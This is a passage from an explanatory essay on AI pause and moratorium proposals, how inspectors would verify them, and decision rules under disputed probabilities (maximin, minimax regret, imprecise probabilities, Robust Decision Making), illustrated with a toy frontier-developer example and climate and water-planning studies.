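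Some of the companies' own proposals also make stopping the default unless safety is shown. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI already has a similar rule for individual alarms, under which staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a warning of a serious breach is false. Amodei's proposals for legislation, as Diario TI describes them, include both kinds of default. A much more capable model could not help to build its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. This restriction is a pause, because it ends unless a qualified agency extends it. Models above certain capability thresholds could not advance further without matching improvements in safety, which is closer to a moratorium.

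A moratorium could also backfire. Ord accepts that it might provoke a backlash, or let companies accumulate computing power while they wait. Many might advance to just below the limit and race when the ban ended. But people might get used to a long ban, and investors would have less reason to fund technology nobody could use. If the main worry was that companies would stockpile chips, governments could restrict the few companies that make essential chipmaking equipment.

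He also thinks that moral norms could help stop AI development. Intellectuals of a century ago would have been surprised that people can now alter human genes but hardly anybody tries to breed superior humans. Most people think it is wrong, so no inspectors are needed to prevent it. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because a cloned child gives a company or an army no immediate advantage, while a more capable AI system might.

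### What inspectors would have to show

Each party to an agreement needs evidence that the others have stopped. Inspectors would have to account for all large stocks of AI chips, and show that nobody is using them to train forbidden models and that no existing model exceeds the agreed limit. They would also have to find any breach before it gave the violator a decisive lead.

Ord suggests chips that report their location and shut down if someone blocks the signal, physical inspections, and equal reductions in computing power. He notes that during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union sawed bombers in half and left the pieces where the other side's spy planes could see them. Governments could similarly destroy equal numbers of chips.

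That would prove those chips were gone, but not that no others existed. Ord notes that nobody knows how many chips smugglers have taken into China. Deep cuts make hidden stocks more important. If two countries each declare 100 units of computing power and one hides another 20, the cheat has a 20% advantage. After each destroys 80 declared units, the cheat has 40 units and the other country 20. Inspectors would therefore need a reliable count before large reductions were safe.

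Finding the chips doesn't reveal what they are being used for. Amodei relies on embedded evaluators for that, and compares them to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same access, and in November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but said the access fell short of that promise. One of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months, with access to selected models and records. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Such a team could find a lot of evidence about the models it examines, but it could hardly assure a rival that OpenAI has no others.

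Limits on capability also require a measure that everyone accepts. OpenAI has suggested starting with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, along with other tests. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify the scores OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. A company could therefore officially stay within the limit while its systems became much more capable.

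Faster research also leaves inspectors less time to detect cheating. Suppose a country is nine months behind when the leader stops. If it secretly continues at the normal pace, it will catch up in nine months. If AI has made its research four times as fast, it will need just over two. Inspectors who take three months to detect cheating would catch it in time only in the first case. *How to make the future better* adds that improvements in software alone might produce huge gains in capability, and those would be harder to detect than new data centres.

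The same essay gives a more hopeful answer on whether countries would want to cheat. It argues that the United States and China would each probably find out if the other sped up, and that they choose repeatedly whether to hold back. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 3 a year to each country. A country that cheats gets 5 in the first year, but then both race and each gets 1 a year. If the rivalry has a 90% chance of continuing each year, the expected total is 30 from restraint and 14 from cheating.

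This reasoning assumes that a party that cheats has to live with the consequences. If cheating brought a chance w of winning outright, and winning was worth 100, then cheating would be worth 100w + 14(1 − w), which exceeds the 30 from cooperating once w is above about 19%. Cooperation should therefore be easiest while AI systems are still too weak to give anyone a decisive victory, and an early agreement also gives the parties more time to build trust.

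### The case against slowing down

Rivals outside an agreement to stop would gain from it. Amodei refuses to stop mainly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, pose a similar problem. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites Mozilla's estimate that the best of them trailed the leading closed American models by just over four months in September. Many of these models come from China. A slowdown longer than that gap could give their developers the lead if it did not bind them.

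The companies asking for rules also stand to gain from them. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, quoted in the same article, thinks many of their fears are genuine but notes that cheaper competitors threaten their business. Rules that those competitors could not afford to follow would protect the companies that proposed them. Amodei would apply his rules only to frontier companies, which would exempt small firms but not a new competitor that has just caught up. The companies' interest in the rules doesn't make the risks less real, but it is a good reason not to let the largest companies set the thresholds.

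Delaying AI also delays its benefits. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If a technology could prevent all deaths, a six-week delay would lead to about seven million deaths, based on Bostrom's figure for daily deaths. A pause by one company would delay the technology by less than the length of the pause, because other companies would carry on, but an effective worldwide ban could delay it for as long as the ban lasted.

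Enforcement could concentrate power as well. One way to slow down safely is to give a single country or project a long enough lead that it can stop without being overtaken. *How to make the future better* warns that this could produce one extremely powerful body, and that whoever controls superintelligence might gradually become something like a world government. It prefers a coalition of democracies that balance one another, a fully global project, or a leading country in which several companies share power. OpenAI argues for commercial competition partly because it limits the concentration of power, but competition also makes it harder for any one company to stop.

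The American government has so far refused to slow AI down. In September President Trump promised never to "stifle" the technology, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). The White House accord on outside auditors and internal controls is voluntary, and the new channel with China is for discussing AI and reporting incidents, not for limiting development. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). OpenAI's record partly supports him, since the company paused twice without any law requiring it to. But both pauses followed incidents and ended within weeks, so they are poor evidence that companies would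 stop for a year if the problem took that long to solve.

### Arrangements that expire

People who fear permanent control may accept a limit more readily if it is temporary. *How to make the future better* suggests that major new laws and institutions should lapse after a fixed period, perhaps 20 years, unless legislators renew them. Thomas Jefferson wanted every law to expire after 19 years because he thought the earth belonged to the living. The essay recommends such clauses especially for AI rights, the use of space resources and the governance of any national or international project to build AGI, where nobody yet knows the right answer. The period could also be measured in computation done instead of years, so that the review would come sooner if AI sped up events.

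Intelsat, the multinational project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements started after five years, and the resulting agreements took effect four years later. The promise of a later negotiation helped persuade other countries to join a project led by the United States. Intelsat is a useful but imperfect precedent for an international AI project. Its partners could renegotiate because none of them had gained overwhelming power over the others in the meantime, but a country that controlled superintelligence after five years might have no reason to renegotiate.

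A limit can also be written to take effect only when some condition is met. Governments could agree now to restrict the use of space resources once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's, or once AI begins to improve itself explosively. They could also require international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system or claims anything there. Few companies would lose money by accepting such a clause today, so it may be easiest to adopt one now. The condition has to be easy to check, though. Statisticians could measure the space economy fairly well, but countries might argue for months over whether an intelligence explosion had begun, a serious delay if the explosion lasted only a year.

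A moratorium stays in force until legislators lift it, whereas a measure with an expiry clause ends unless they renew it. If a moratorium on superintelligence needs renewal every five years, it becomes what Ord calls a pause, and it can lapse because parliament is deadlocked. Without a renewal requirement, the agency that enforces the moratorium may become permanent, because a deadlocked parliament can't abolish it either.

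One solution is to give the ban and the agency different defaults. A ban is easier to reverse than the release of a superintelligence, so the ban could stay in force until governments voted to lift it. The agency's powers could expire, so that it had to justify them regularly. If those powers lapsed before governments agreed on a replacement, the ban would have no inspectors and would depend on trust. Letting the old agency continue until a new one is ready would prevent this, but it would also give the old agency's supporters a reason to prolong the negotiations.

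## Choosing when the probabilities are disputed

Governments that negotiate a ban on superintelligence will probably disagree about how dangerous it is, and none can prove the others wrong. The developer in the opening example has the same problem. It assigned a probability of 0.3 to the future in which safety is hard, but some of its engineers might defend 0.2 and others 0.5.

It helps to find out first how much the disagreement matters. Keep the probability that a rival is close at 0.2, and let p be the probability that safety is hard, so that safety is easy with probability 0.8 − p. The three actions then have these expected values:

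- Full speed: 92 − 100p
- Tested stages: 70 − 30p
- Moratorium: 39 + 15p

Full speed is best if p is below about 0.31, staging is best from there up to about 0.69, and the moratorium is best above that. Two people who put p at 0.35 and 0.65 would therefore both choose staging, although one thinks the danger is nearly twice as likely. If their estimates were 0.30 and 0.33, one would choose full speed and the other staging.

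The chance of a close rival has little effect on the choice between full speed and staging. Raising that chance from zero to 50% raises the threshold from 29% to 36%. The payoffs matter more. If staging were worth 90 instead of 80 when safety is easy, because the developer could speed up after good results, the threshold would fall from 31% to 23%.

If estimates of p range from 0.2 to 0.5, they fall on both sides of the threshold. Full speed beats staging by 8 points at one end of the range and loses by 13 at the other, so the developer needs a decision rule that doesn't require agreement on p.

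### Rules that use no probabilities

The oldest rules look only at the payoffs. The table repeats them and adds three scores for each action.

| Action | Safety is easy | Safety is hard | A rival is close | Worst payoff | Plain average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 100 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 53.3 | 55 |
| Tested stages | 80 | 50 | 30 | 30 | 53.3 | 30 |
| Moratorium | 40 | 55 | 35 | 35 | 43.3 | 60 |

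Maximin picks the action with the best worst payoff, which is the moratorium. This is appealing because the moratorium guarantees at least 35 in every future, so nobody can undermine the choice with a different forecast. But maximin ignores every payoff except each action's worst. If staging were worth a million when safety is easy, maximin would still choose the moratorium for the five extra points it gives when a rival is close.

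Maximin can also make evidence useless. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, imagines a man who suspects that his ladder is defective. If he throws it away and buys another, he loses 1. If he uses it, he gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10 if it is not. Under maximin he throws it away no matter how well it does in tests, because a defective ladder might have passed them. In the earlier choice between deploying a system and abandoning it, a developer that followed maximin would abandon the system however many good results it got.

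The guarantee is also weaker than it looks, because each payoff is an average. In an earlier calculation, for instance, staging's payoff of 50 included a three-in-eight chance of catastrophe. If that catastrophe gets its own column, staging's worst payoff drops to 0. A moratorium could also collapse and lead to catastrophe, so a detailed enough table would probably give all three actions a worst payoff of 0, and maximin would rank them equally.

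Hurwicz's rule is less gloomy. It scores each action by

α × best payoff + (1 − α) × worst payoff

where α measures optimism on a scale from 0 to 1. The developer should choose the moratorium if α is below 1/6, staging if it is between 1/6 and 0.6, and full speed if it is higher. This at least makes a board state how pessimistic it is being. However, the middle payoff has no effect. Staging's payoff when safety is hard could fall from 50 to 31 without changing its score, although that is the future in which testing is supposed to help. Nothing in the evidence fixes α either, so people who could not agree on p may end up arguing about α instead.

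Equal weighting, the Laplace rule mentioned earlier, relies on having no reason to favour any future over another. It gives full speed and staging the same score, 53.3. But this result depends on how the developer describes the futures, as it did when counting acceptable plans. If the developer splits "safety is hard" into sudden and gradual failures, with the same payoffs in both, staging wins by 52.5 to 40. If it instead splits "a rival is close" into a domestic and a foreign rival, full speed wins by 55 to 47.5.

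One could instead weight the values of p equally. Starr's domain criterion, which Mogensen and Thorstad discuss, does this by picking the action that is best under the largest share of probability assignments. Staging is best over 62% of the range from 0.2 to 0.5, so the criterion picks it. This avoids the problem with splitting columns, but it ignores how much worse an action is than the best one under the remaining assignments.

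### Minimising regret

An action's regret in a given future is how much worse it does than the best action available in that future. If a rival is close, full speed is worth 60 and staging only 30, so staging has a regret of 30. Minimax regret picks the action whose largest regret is smallest. Here it picks staging, whose largest regret is 30, compared with 55 for full speed and 60 for the moratorium.

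Savage suggested a defence of this rule. He preferred the word "loss" to "regret" because people may never find out how much their mistakes lost them. If a critic claims to know from experience that another action is better, the person who followed the rule can answer that her choice can't lose more than a known amount, whereas the critic's could lose much more. Savage thought this persuasive only when the known amount is small. Staging's largest regret is 30, nearly a third of the whole scale, so the defence is weak here. It would be stronger if a test that used up only 2 points revealed the true future before the developer had to choose, because the developer's largest regret would then be 2.

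Savage's version of the rule also allows people to choose at random. If the developer drew lots, with a 31% chance of full speed, 53% of staging and 15% of the moratorium, its largest expected regret would fall from 30 to about 20. A company would probably struggle to explain this procedure to the public. The rule can also lead to plainly bad choices, as Savage showed with the example of an even-money bet that the internal combustion engine would be obsolete in American cars by 1970. Under minimax regret, a person offered this bet should toss a coin to decide whether to accept, though almost anyone would have preferred to bet against it. People who can't agree on a probability may still know a good deal, but the rule doesn't use that knowledge.

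Regret also depends on which other actions are available. Suppose the developer's government adds a fourth option, sabotaging the rival's data centres. It is worth 95 if a rival is close, because it ends the race, and 0 in the other two futures, because it needlessly starts a catastrophic war. The best payoff when a rival is close rises from 60 to 95, so the largest regrets become 55 for full speed, 65 for staging, 60 for the moratorium and 100 for sabotage. To minimise the largest regret, the developer should now choose full speed instead of staging, even though the only change was to add an option it rejects. An adviser who wanted full speed could therefore get it recommended by proposing an option that nobody would choose.

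The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection. Savage compared the rule to a customer who buys a duck instead of a chicken after seeing that the butcher also has geese. Savage accepted that the rule can't be identifying the best action, and defended it only as a rule of thumb for cases where "best" has no clear meaning. He added that the switch is less strange in a group, since a committee about to order chicken might well compromise on duck after learning that some members could have had goose. That seems a fair defence of a compromise between parties, but it doesn't apply to a developer deciding for itself.

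### Guarding against the worst probabilities

These rules throw away everything the developer knows about the odds. If it can at least rule out values of p below 0.2 and above 0.5, it can use what is left. Imprecise probabilities are a set of probability assignments, all compatible with the evidence, used in place of a single one. Maxmin expected utility, which some writers call Γ-maximin, works out each action's lowest expected value over the set and picks the action for which this is highest:

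score of A = the lowest EV(A) under any assignment in the set

| Action | Expected value if p = 0.2 | Expected value if p = 0.5 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 72 | 42 | 42 |
| Tested stages | 64 | 55 | 55 |
| Moratorium | 42 | 46.5 | 42 |

The developer should choose staging. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), Gilboa and Schmeidler showed which patterns of preference this formula represents. They assume two things beyond standard conditions such as complete and transitive preferences.

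Gilboa and Schmeidler assume uncertainty aversion, which means that hedging between two equally good options never makes a person worse off. Suppose she wins 100 for guessing the colour of a marble drawn from an urn with an unknown mix of black and white. Either guess might have almost no chance of being right, but if she tosses a coin to decide which colour to name, she has a 50% chance of winning whatever the mix. They also assume certainty-independence, which means that if she prefers one option to another, she still does when both are combined, in the same proportions, with the same guaranteed outcome. A guaranteed outcome can't hedge anything, so it gives her no reason to change her mind.

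The result makes maxmin look less like an irrational expectation of bad luck, since it follows from a fairly short list of reasonable-sounding conditions. But maxmin still bases the choice entirely on the most pessimistic probability assignment. A developer whose evidence allows any p from 1% to 35% has to choose staging, just as it would if it were sure that p was 35%.

The rule can also make a person pay to stay ignorant. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele 2016) gives an example with two urns that hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin selects an urn, and somebody draws a marble from it. A bet on black wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white.

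Before she knows which urn the coin selected, the chance of black is exactly one half, so the bet is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 and she should take it. Suppose she can find out for free which urn it was. Either urn might contain only black marbles or none, so once she knows the urn, her probability for black ranges from 0 to 1. The lowest expected value of the bet is then −1, and she refuses it. She knows in advance that she will refuse, because the same reasoning applies to both urns. Finding out therefore leaves her with 0 instead of a bet worth 1, so she should pay anything less than 1 to avoid it.

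Her plans are also inconsistent over time. Before she learns which urn it is, her best plan is to take the bet in either case, but once she learns, she will refuse it in either case. A developer could be in the same position if it had two untried designs and knew only that one was as safe as the other was dangerous. It might be better off not learning which one it had built.

A person who assigns one definite probability to each outcome never has this problem. The statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence can't lower her expected value, for much the same reason that quasi-option value can't be negative. Bradley and Steele explain the difference by comparing a set of rival probability assignments to a committee whose members each have a definite opinion. Every member would welcome the information if she alone made the decision afterwards. But the committee will decide, and the members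 know it will give in to whoever is most afraid of the bet. Governments may sometimes refuse to commission a study for a similar reason.

### When several actions are permissible

A more modest approach uses the range only to rule actions out. The Liberal rule, as Mogensen and Thorstad call it, permits any action that is best under at least one probability assignment in the range. With p from 0.2 to 0.5, it permits full speed and staging but not the moratorium. Maximality permits an action unless a single alternative is better under every assignment. It also rules out the moratorium here, because staging is better than the moratorium throughout the range.

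These two rules can disagree about compromises. Suppose a half-hearted testing programme is worth 89, 24 and 44 in the three futures, so its expected value is 80 − 65p. For every value of p, either full speed or staging is better, so the Liberal rule excludes the programme. But it beats staging by 67 to 64 when p is 0.2, and full speed by 47.5 to 42 when p is 0.5. No single alternative beats it for every value of p, so maximality permits it. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues contrast both rules with maxmin in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. Troffaes (2018) uses a small numerical example in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* to show how such criteria differ. One criterion he compares is an optimistic counterpart of maxmin that picks the action with the highest best case, which for our developer would be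 full speed.

The permissive rules are attractive because they yield a preference only when the evidence supports one. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* uses these rules and maxmin in separate roles. It calls a choice objectively rational if its expected value is at least as high as the alternative's under every probability assignment in the set, and subjectively rational if its lowest expected value across the set is at least as high as the alternative's. Preferring staging to the moratorium is rational in both senses, but preferring staging to full speed is only subjectively rational.

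The rules may permit alarming choices, though. If p could be anything from 0.31 to 0.8, full speed is permissible because it is very slightly better than staging when p is 0.31, even though it is worth only 12 when p is 0.8, compared with 51 for the moratorium. Mogensen and Thorstad object that one member of the committee can in effect veto everyone else's objections to an action. The opposite rule, which permits only actions that are best under every assignment, would leave the developer with no permissible action.

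Better evidence may settle what the rule leaves open. Suppose a test has a 40% chance of giving a good result if safety is hard and a 90% chance otherwise. After a good result, the range of 20–50% for p becomes about 10–31%, and full speed is best across the whole range. After a bad result, it becomes about 60–86%, and full speed is no longer permissible. This works only if the initial range is fairly narrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* explains that someone whose range for a hypothesis runs from 0 to 1 will still have that range after seeing such evidence, so a developer that claims to know nothing about p can't learn about it from the test.

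### The case for a single best guess

The alternative is to settle on one set of probabilities and maximise expected value. The philosopher John Broome recommends this for climate policy, according to Mogensen and Thorstad. He concedes that the evidence doesn't fix the probabilities, but thinks people should do their best with them because expected value theory is so well founded.

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, gives a more forceful argument. Somebody will be offered two bets in quick succession on whether it will rain tomorrow:

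- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5, so it would be foolish to refuse both. Someone who assigns rain a single probability and cares only about the expected amount of money would never do so, because she would refuse A only if that probability were above 60% and B only if it were below 40%. But suppose her probability is the whole range from 10% to 80%. The expected value of A alone then ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and that of B alone from −$7.50 to $10. Permissive rules let her refuse each bet, and so forgo a guaranteed $5.

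Elga concluded that no acceptable rule for imprecise probabilities avoids this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he has since accepted a correction, after several philosophers found a rule that does. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend maxmin against him. A maxmin chooser who looks ahead can see that if she takes A, she will also take B, because a certain $5 beats a bet that might be worth −$5. If she refuses A, she will refuse B too and end up with nothing. So she takes both. Maxmin therefore passes Elga's test, but the same rule led her to pay to remain ignorant about the urns.

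Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that a rule may reasonably permit somebody to refuse both bets. They respond similarly on free evidence, showing that maximality sometimes permits a person to avoid it but never requires her to. This position is defensible, but it does little to help a government whose successive ministers each make a permissible choice and together forgo a certain gain.

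The usual complaint against best guesses is false precision. Elga's example is a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It would be odd to insist that the chance of toothpaste coming next is exactly 54%. One might instead keep a range of probabilities and bet according to its midpoint. For the developer, the midpoint is 35%, which would favour staging. Elga replies that if the evidence can't justify an exact probability, it can't justify exact betting odds either. In his errata, he adds that the midpoint rule is even worse than he had claimed, because a person who follows it may bet in ways that match no single set of probabilities.

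Another of Savage's arguments for precision is that a person who can say how likely each value of p is already has a single probability, the average. If the developer thinks 0.2, 0.35 and 0.5 are equally likely, it should act as if p were 0.35. Defenders of imprecise probabilities answer that the evidence is too thin to justify any single number, so they are not guessing at a correct one and have nothing to average.

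Mogensen and Thorstad describe a more practical worry, that the action which looks best under the best guess may be terrible under other probabilities the evidence allows. At p = 0.3, full speed wins by one point, but at p = 0.5 it would lose by thirteen. A defender of best guesses can reply that her estimate of 0.3 already gives the higher values their due weight. That is a good answer only if she did weigh them, rather than settling on the first number that seemed reasonable. Reporting the threshold of 0.31 along with the guess would at least show others how small a change in p would reverse the choice.

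### Combining several people's estimates

A best guess can combine several people's forecasts, but the decision can then depend on the method used to combine them. Suppose three directors of the company put p at 10%, 25% and 65%. Their average is 33%, which favours staging, but their median is 25%, which favours full speed.

Savage suggested a different procedure for groups, such as an ideal jury, whose members want the same thing but believe different things. Each member uses her own probabilities to work out how much worse each action is than the one she considers best. The group then picks the action for which the largest of these losses is smallest. The most optimistic director would rate staging 15 points below her best action, while the most pessimistic would consider no action better. The pessimist would rate full speed 23.5 points below her best action, and the optimist would rate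 the moratorium 41.5 points below hers. The directors would therefore choose staging, and none of them would think it a disastrous mistake.

Savage himself called this rule "flagrantly undemocratic". If ninety-nine directors put p at 10% and one put it at 65%, the rule would still require them to choose staging. Members could also get their way by exaggerating. A majority vote would prevent one director from overriding the rest, but it would ignore how much the losing side thinks is at stake.

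People can sometimes agree on a procedure without agreeing about the facts. In another of Savage's examples, Peter is certain that 55% of a large electorate voted for a measure, Paul is certain that 55% voted against it, and they have to make a joint bet on which side won. If they agree to follow a random sample of 1,001 ballots, each thinks there is only about a 0.08% chance that the sample will mislead them, so both can readily accept the procedure, though neither expects to change his mind. Optimists and pessimists about AI could similarly agree to let a future test decide, provided both considered it reliable. But after the result, one side will think it lost through an improbable accident and will want to break the agreement, so they would need to make the agreement binding before the test.

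### Tiny probabilities of vast value

Another weakness of best guesses is that a tiny probability of an extremely valuable future can decide the choice. Suppose an adviser claims there is a one-in-a-million chance that a moratorium would lead to a future worth 100 million on the table's scale. This raises the moratorium's expected value from 43.5 to 143.5, far above that of the other actions. A second adviser could then claim a two-in-a-million chance that full speed would lead to an equally valuable future. The developer's decision would now depend on a one-in-a-million difference between two probabilities that nobody can estimate, and the three ordinary futures would hardly matter.

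One response is to ignore all probabilities below some cut-off. Savage thought that any such cut-off would be ill defined, and it is also dangerous when decisions are repeated. If a developer ignores risks below one in a million and runs 10,000 experiments, each with a one-in-two-million chance of catastrophe, it ignores a total risk of about 0.5%. It could also justify ignoring almost any risk by dividing it into scenarios that each fall below the cut-off.

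A limit on value works better in this case, despite the drawbacks discussed earlier. If no future can be worth more than 10,000 on the table's scale, a one-in-a-million chance of the best one adds at most 0.01 to the expected value. Another response is to distrust the estimate. Under the formula for noisy forecasts that Thorstad borrows, a claim with almost no evidence should barely change anyone's expectations, however large the number. This is probably the best reply to the two advisers, though it works only for someone who did not already expect such enormous values.

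Giving up precise probabilities doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the developer says only that the chance of the wonderful future is between zero and one in a million. Maxmin then treats the chance as zero, which seems sensible. But if an action has the same range of chances of leading to a future as bad as that one is good, maxmin uses the one-in-a-million chance and takes 100 points off the action's value. Anyone can therefore rule out an action by describing a bad enough future it might lead to. Under the permissive rules, describing a good enough future can make almost any action permissible.

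The main risks in the developer's choice do not have tiny probabilities. The developer gives a 30% chance to the future in which full speed ends in catastrophe, and even a colleague who thought that far too pessimistic might say 5%. If the developer ignored every possibility less likely than one in a thousand, its table would still have all three columns.

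## Testing policies across many simulated futures

A table with three columns is too coarse for most real policies. For instance, whether a moratorium holds may depend on how close the rival is, how fast research has become and how quickly inspectors work, each of which could take many values. Robust Decision Making (RDM), which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed at RAND around 2000, uses a computer to work through the combinations.

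RDM grew out of an argument about war games. In 1982, as a British fleet sailed to retake the Falkland Islands from Argentina, sceptics at RAND challenged colleagues who favoured combat simulations to predict the outcome before the fleet arrived. Everyone knew which forces each side had, but the modellers declined, saying that their simulations gave insight, not predictions. The sceptics questioned the value of insight from a model whose predictions nobody could trust. RDM's founders came to think that such a model can still show which assumptions a plan depends on.

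### The procedure

An RDM study usually goes through these steps, often several times:

1. Build a model that links policies to outcomes, and agree on how to measure success.
2. List the policies to compare.
3. Give each uncertain input a plausible range.
4. Run every policy through hundreds or thousands of combinations of inputs, each of which is one possible future.
5. Work out each policy's regret in each future, or whether it meets a fixed goal.
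6. Find the conditions under which each policy fails.
7. Revise the policies, and search for futures that overturn the conclusions.

A toy model with invented numbers extends the earlier example of a country that secretly breaks a moratorium. The moratorium fails if inspectors take longer to detect the cheating than the country takes to catch up (its lag divided by its research speed-up). The lag can be 3, 6, 9 or 12 months, the speed-up 1, 2, 4 or 8, and the detection time 1, 2 or 4 months, which makes 48 futures. Each cell of the table shows how many of four futures, one for each lag, end in failure.

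| Research speed-up | Detection takes 1 month | 2 months | 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 times | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 times | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 8 times | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The moratorium fails in 21 of the 48 futures. In 14 of those, research is at least four times as fast as normal and detection takes at least two months. Only two of the 27 futures where the moratorium succeeds meet both conditions. With dozens of inputs, nobody could spot such a pattern by eye, so analysts use algorithms to search for it, a step they call scenario discovery.

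Given this pattern, the agreement could station inspectors permanently in data centres once research has sped up fourfold. If this cuts the detection time to one month, the number of failures drops to 13. In all of them the cheat starts no more than six months behind, so the next revision would have to deal with close rivals. The search for counterexamples also shows that the moratorium can fail if the cheat has a data centre that inspectors never find, however quickly they work elsewhere.

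*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) calls this running the analysis "backward". Planners usually try to agree on a forecast and then choose a plan to suit it. In RDM they start with a plan and ask what would have to be true for it to fail. People who disagree about the probability of a fourfold speed-up can still agree that the moratorium needs faster inspections if the speed-up happens.

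RDM also helps decide what the columns of the table should be, which most decision theory takes for granted. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, gives a simplified example based on Boston's reservoirs. Researchers set a goal of meeting the city's whole demand for water with 95% reliability, then worked out which combinations of rainfall and temperature would make the existing reservoirs miss it. This reduced a huge range of possible climates to two columns, "too dry" and "wet enough". But "too dry" covers everything from a slight shortfall to a severe drought. A column headed "the moratorium fails" would similarly lump together futures where a rival gains a brief lead and futures where a rival takes permanent control.

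### Carbon taxes and technology subsidies

An early RDM study examined climate policy. Economists generally think a carbon price should be the main tool for cutting greenhouse gas emissions, but they disagree about whether governments should also subsidise clean technology. David Robalino and Robert Lempert (2000) looked for the conditions under which a subsidy would help.

In the model, many simulated producers choose between energy technologies with high, medium and low emissions. They don't know exactly how well a new technology will perform, but they can learn by trying it or by asking others who have. Its cost may also fall as more of them adopt it. A good technology can fail to spread because every producer is waiting for others to try it first.

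The model had thirty uncertain inputs. Robalino and Lempert took plausible ranges for them from earlier research and rejected any combination that did not reproduce economic growth and energy use from 1950 to 2000. That still left far too many combinations to run, so they used a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of candidates by repeatedly varying and recombining them, to pick 1,611 that were as different from one another as possible. All of these matched the past, but their emissions in the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten, so fitting the historical record evidently does little to narrow the range of projections.

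Robalino and Lempert compared a tax, a subsidy, both together and neither, and measured each policy's regret in terms of world economic output. The tax alone and the combination consistently did better than the other two. To choose between these, they identified the five inputs that mattered most:

- how much the cost of clean technology falls as more producers adopt it
- how quickly producers learn from one another
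- how much they dislike risk
- how they weigh a technology's price against its performance
- how much damage climate change does

The combination had lower and less variable regret unless climate damage was small or good technologies faced few obstacles to spreading. Robalino and Lempert also mapped which policy was better for every pair of probabilities that someone might assign to high climate damage and to serious obstacles to adoption. Mogensen and Thorstad report that the combination is preferable when both probabilities are moderate or large. The map shows how the choice of policy depends on two disputed probabilities, just as the 31% threshold showed how the developer's choice depended on one.

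The size of the possible mistakes also favoured the combination, because adding the subsidy when the tax alone was better did relatively little harm, while leaving it out when the combination was better did a lot of harm.

Finally, a second genetic algorithm searched the inputs left out of the comparison for futures that would reverse the conclusion. It ran for most of the time Robalino and Lempert were writing their paper and found no plausible ones. This is reassuring about the thirty inputs, but the algorithm could search only futures that the model could represent.

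### Policies that change on evidence

The tax and the subsidy in the climate study both had rules for when to change them. The tax returned to its starting level in a recession, and the subsidy ended permanently once the technology had either gained enough market share or failed to do so in time. A water agency in southern California later compared plans with and without such rules.

The agency's 25-year plan, written in 2005, ignored climate change. Lempert and colleagues tested it in 200 futures and found that in nearly 120 of them it cost at least 20% more than the agency's best estimate. The plan was most vulnerable to a combination of at least 10% less rain, a drop of at least 3% in the rain reaching underground stores, and larger effects on imported water than expected.

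A fixed plan that included every improvement under consideration would have avoided almost all the expensive futures, but it would have been the hardest to carry out. The alternative was to begin as the 2005 plan did, compare projected supply and demand every five years, and act if the gap passed a set limit. This alone reduced the number of expensive futures to about 30. The agency chose to add more recycling and more storage of water from wet years, which brought the number down to 25.

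Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways, which Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues proposed in 2013, extends this approach to long sequences of decisions. Planners work out when each action would stop meeting its goal, what could replace it, and which early actions would rule those replacements out. They map the possible routes, then choose a first step, the signposts to watch, and what to switch to when one appears.

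Pathways connect robustness with option value. Being able to change course when new evidence arrives has a quasi-option value, which planners lose if their first step closes off the other routes. A fixed policy can also be robust, but only if it does tolerably well in every future from the start. In the toy model, putting inspectors in data centres from the beginning reduces the failures from 21 to 9. Sending them in only after research speeds up fourfold leaves 13 failures, which is two-thirds of the benefit, and countries avoid the intrusion while research is slow. But this works only if someone notices the speed-up and countries let in the inspectors they agreed to years earlier.

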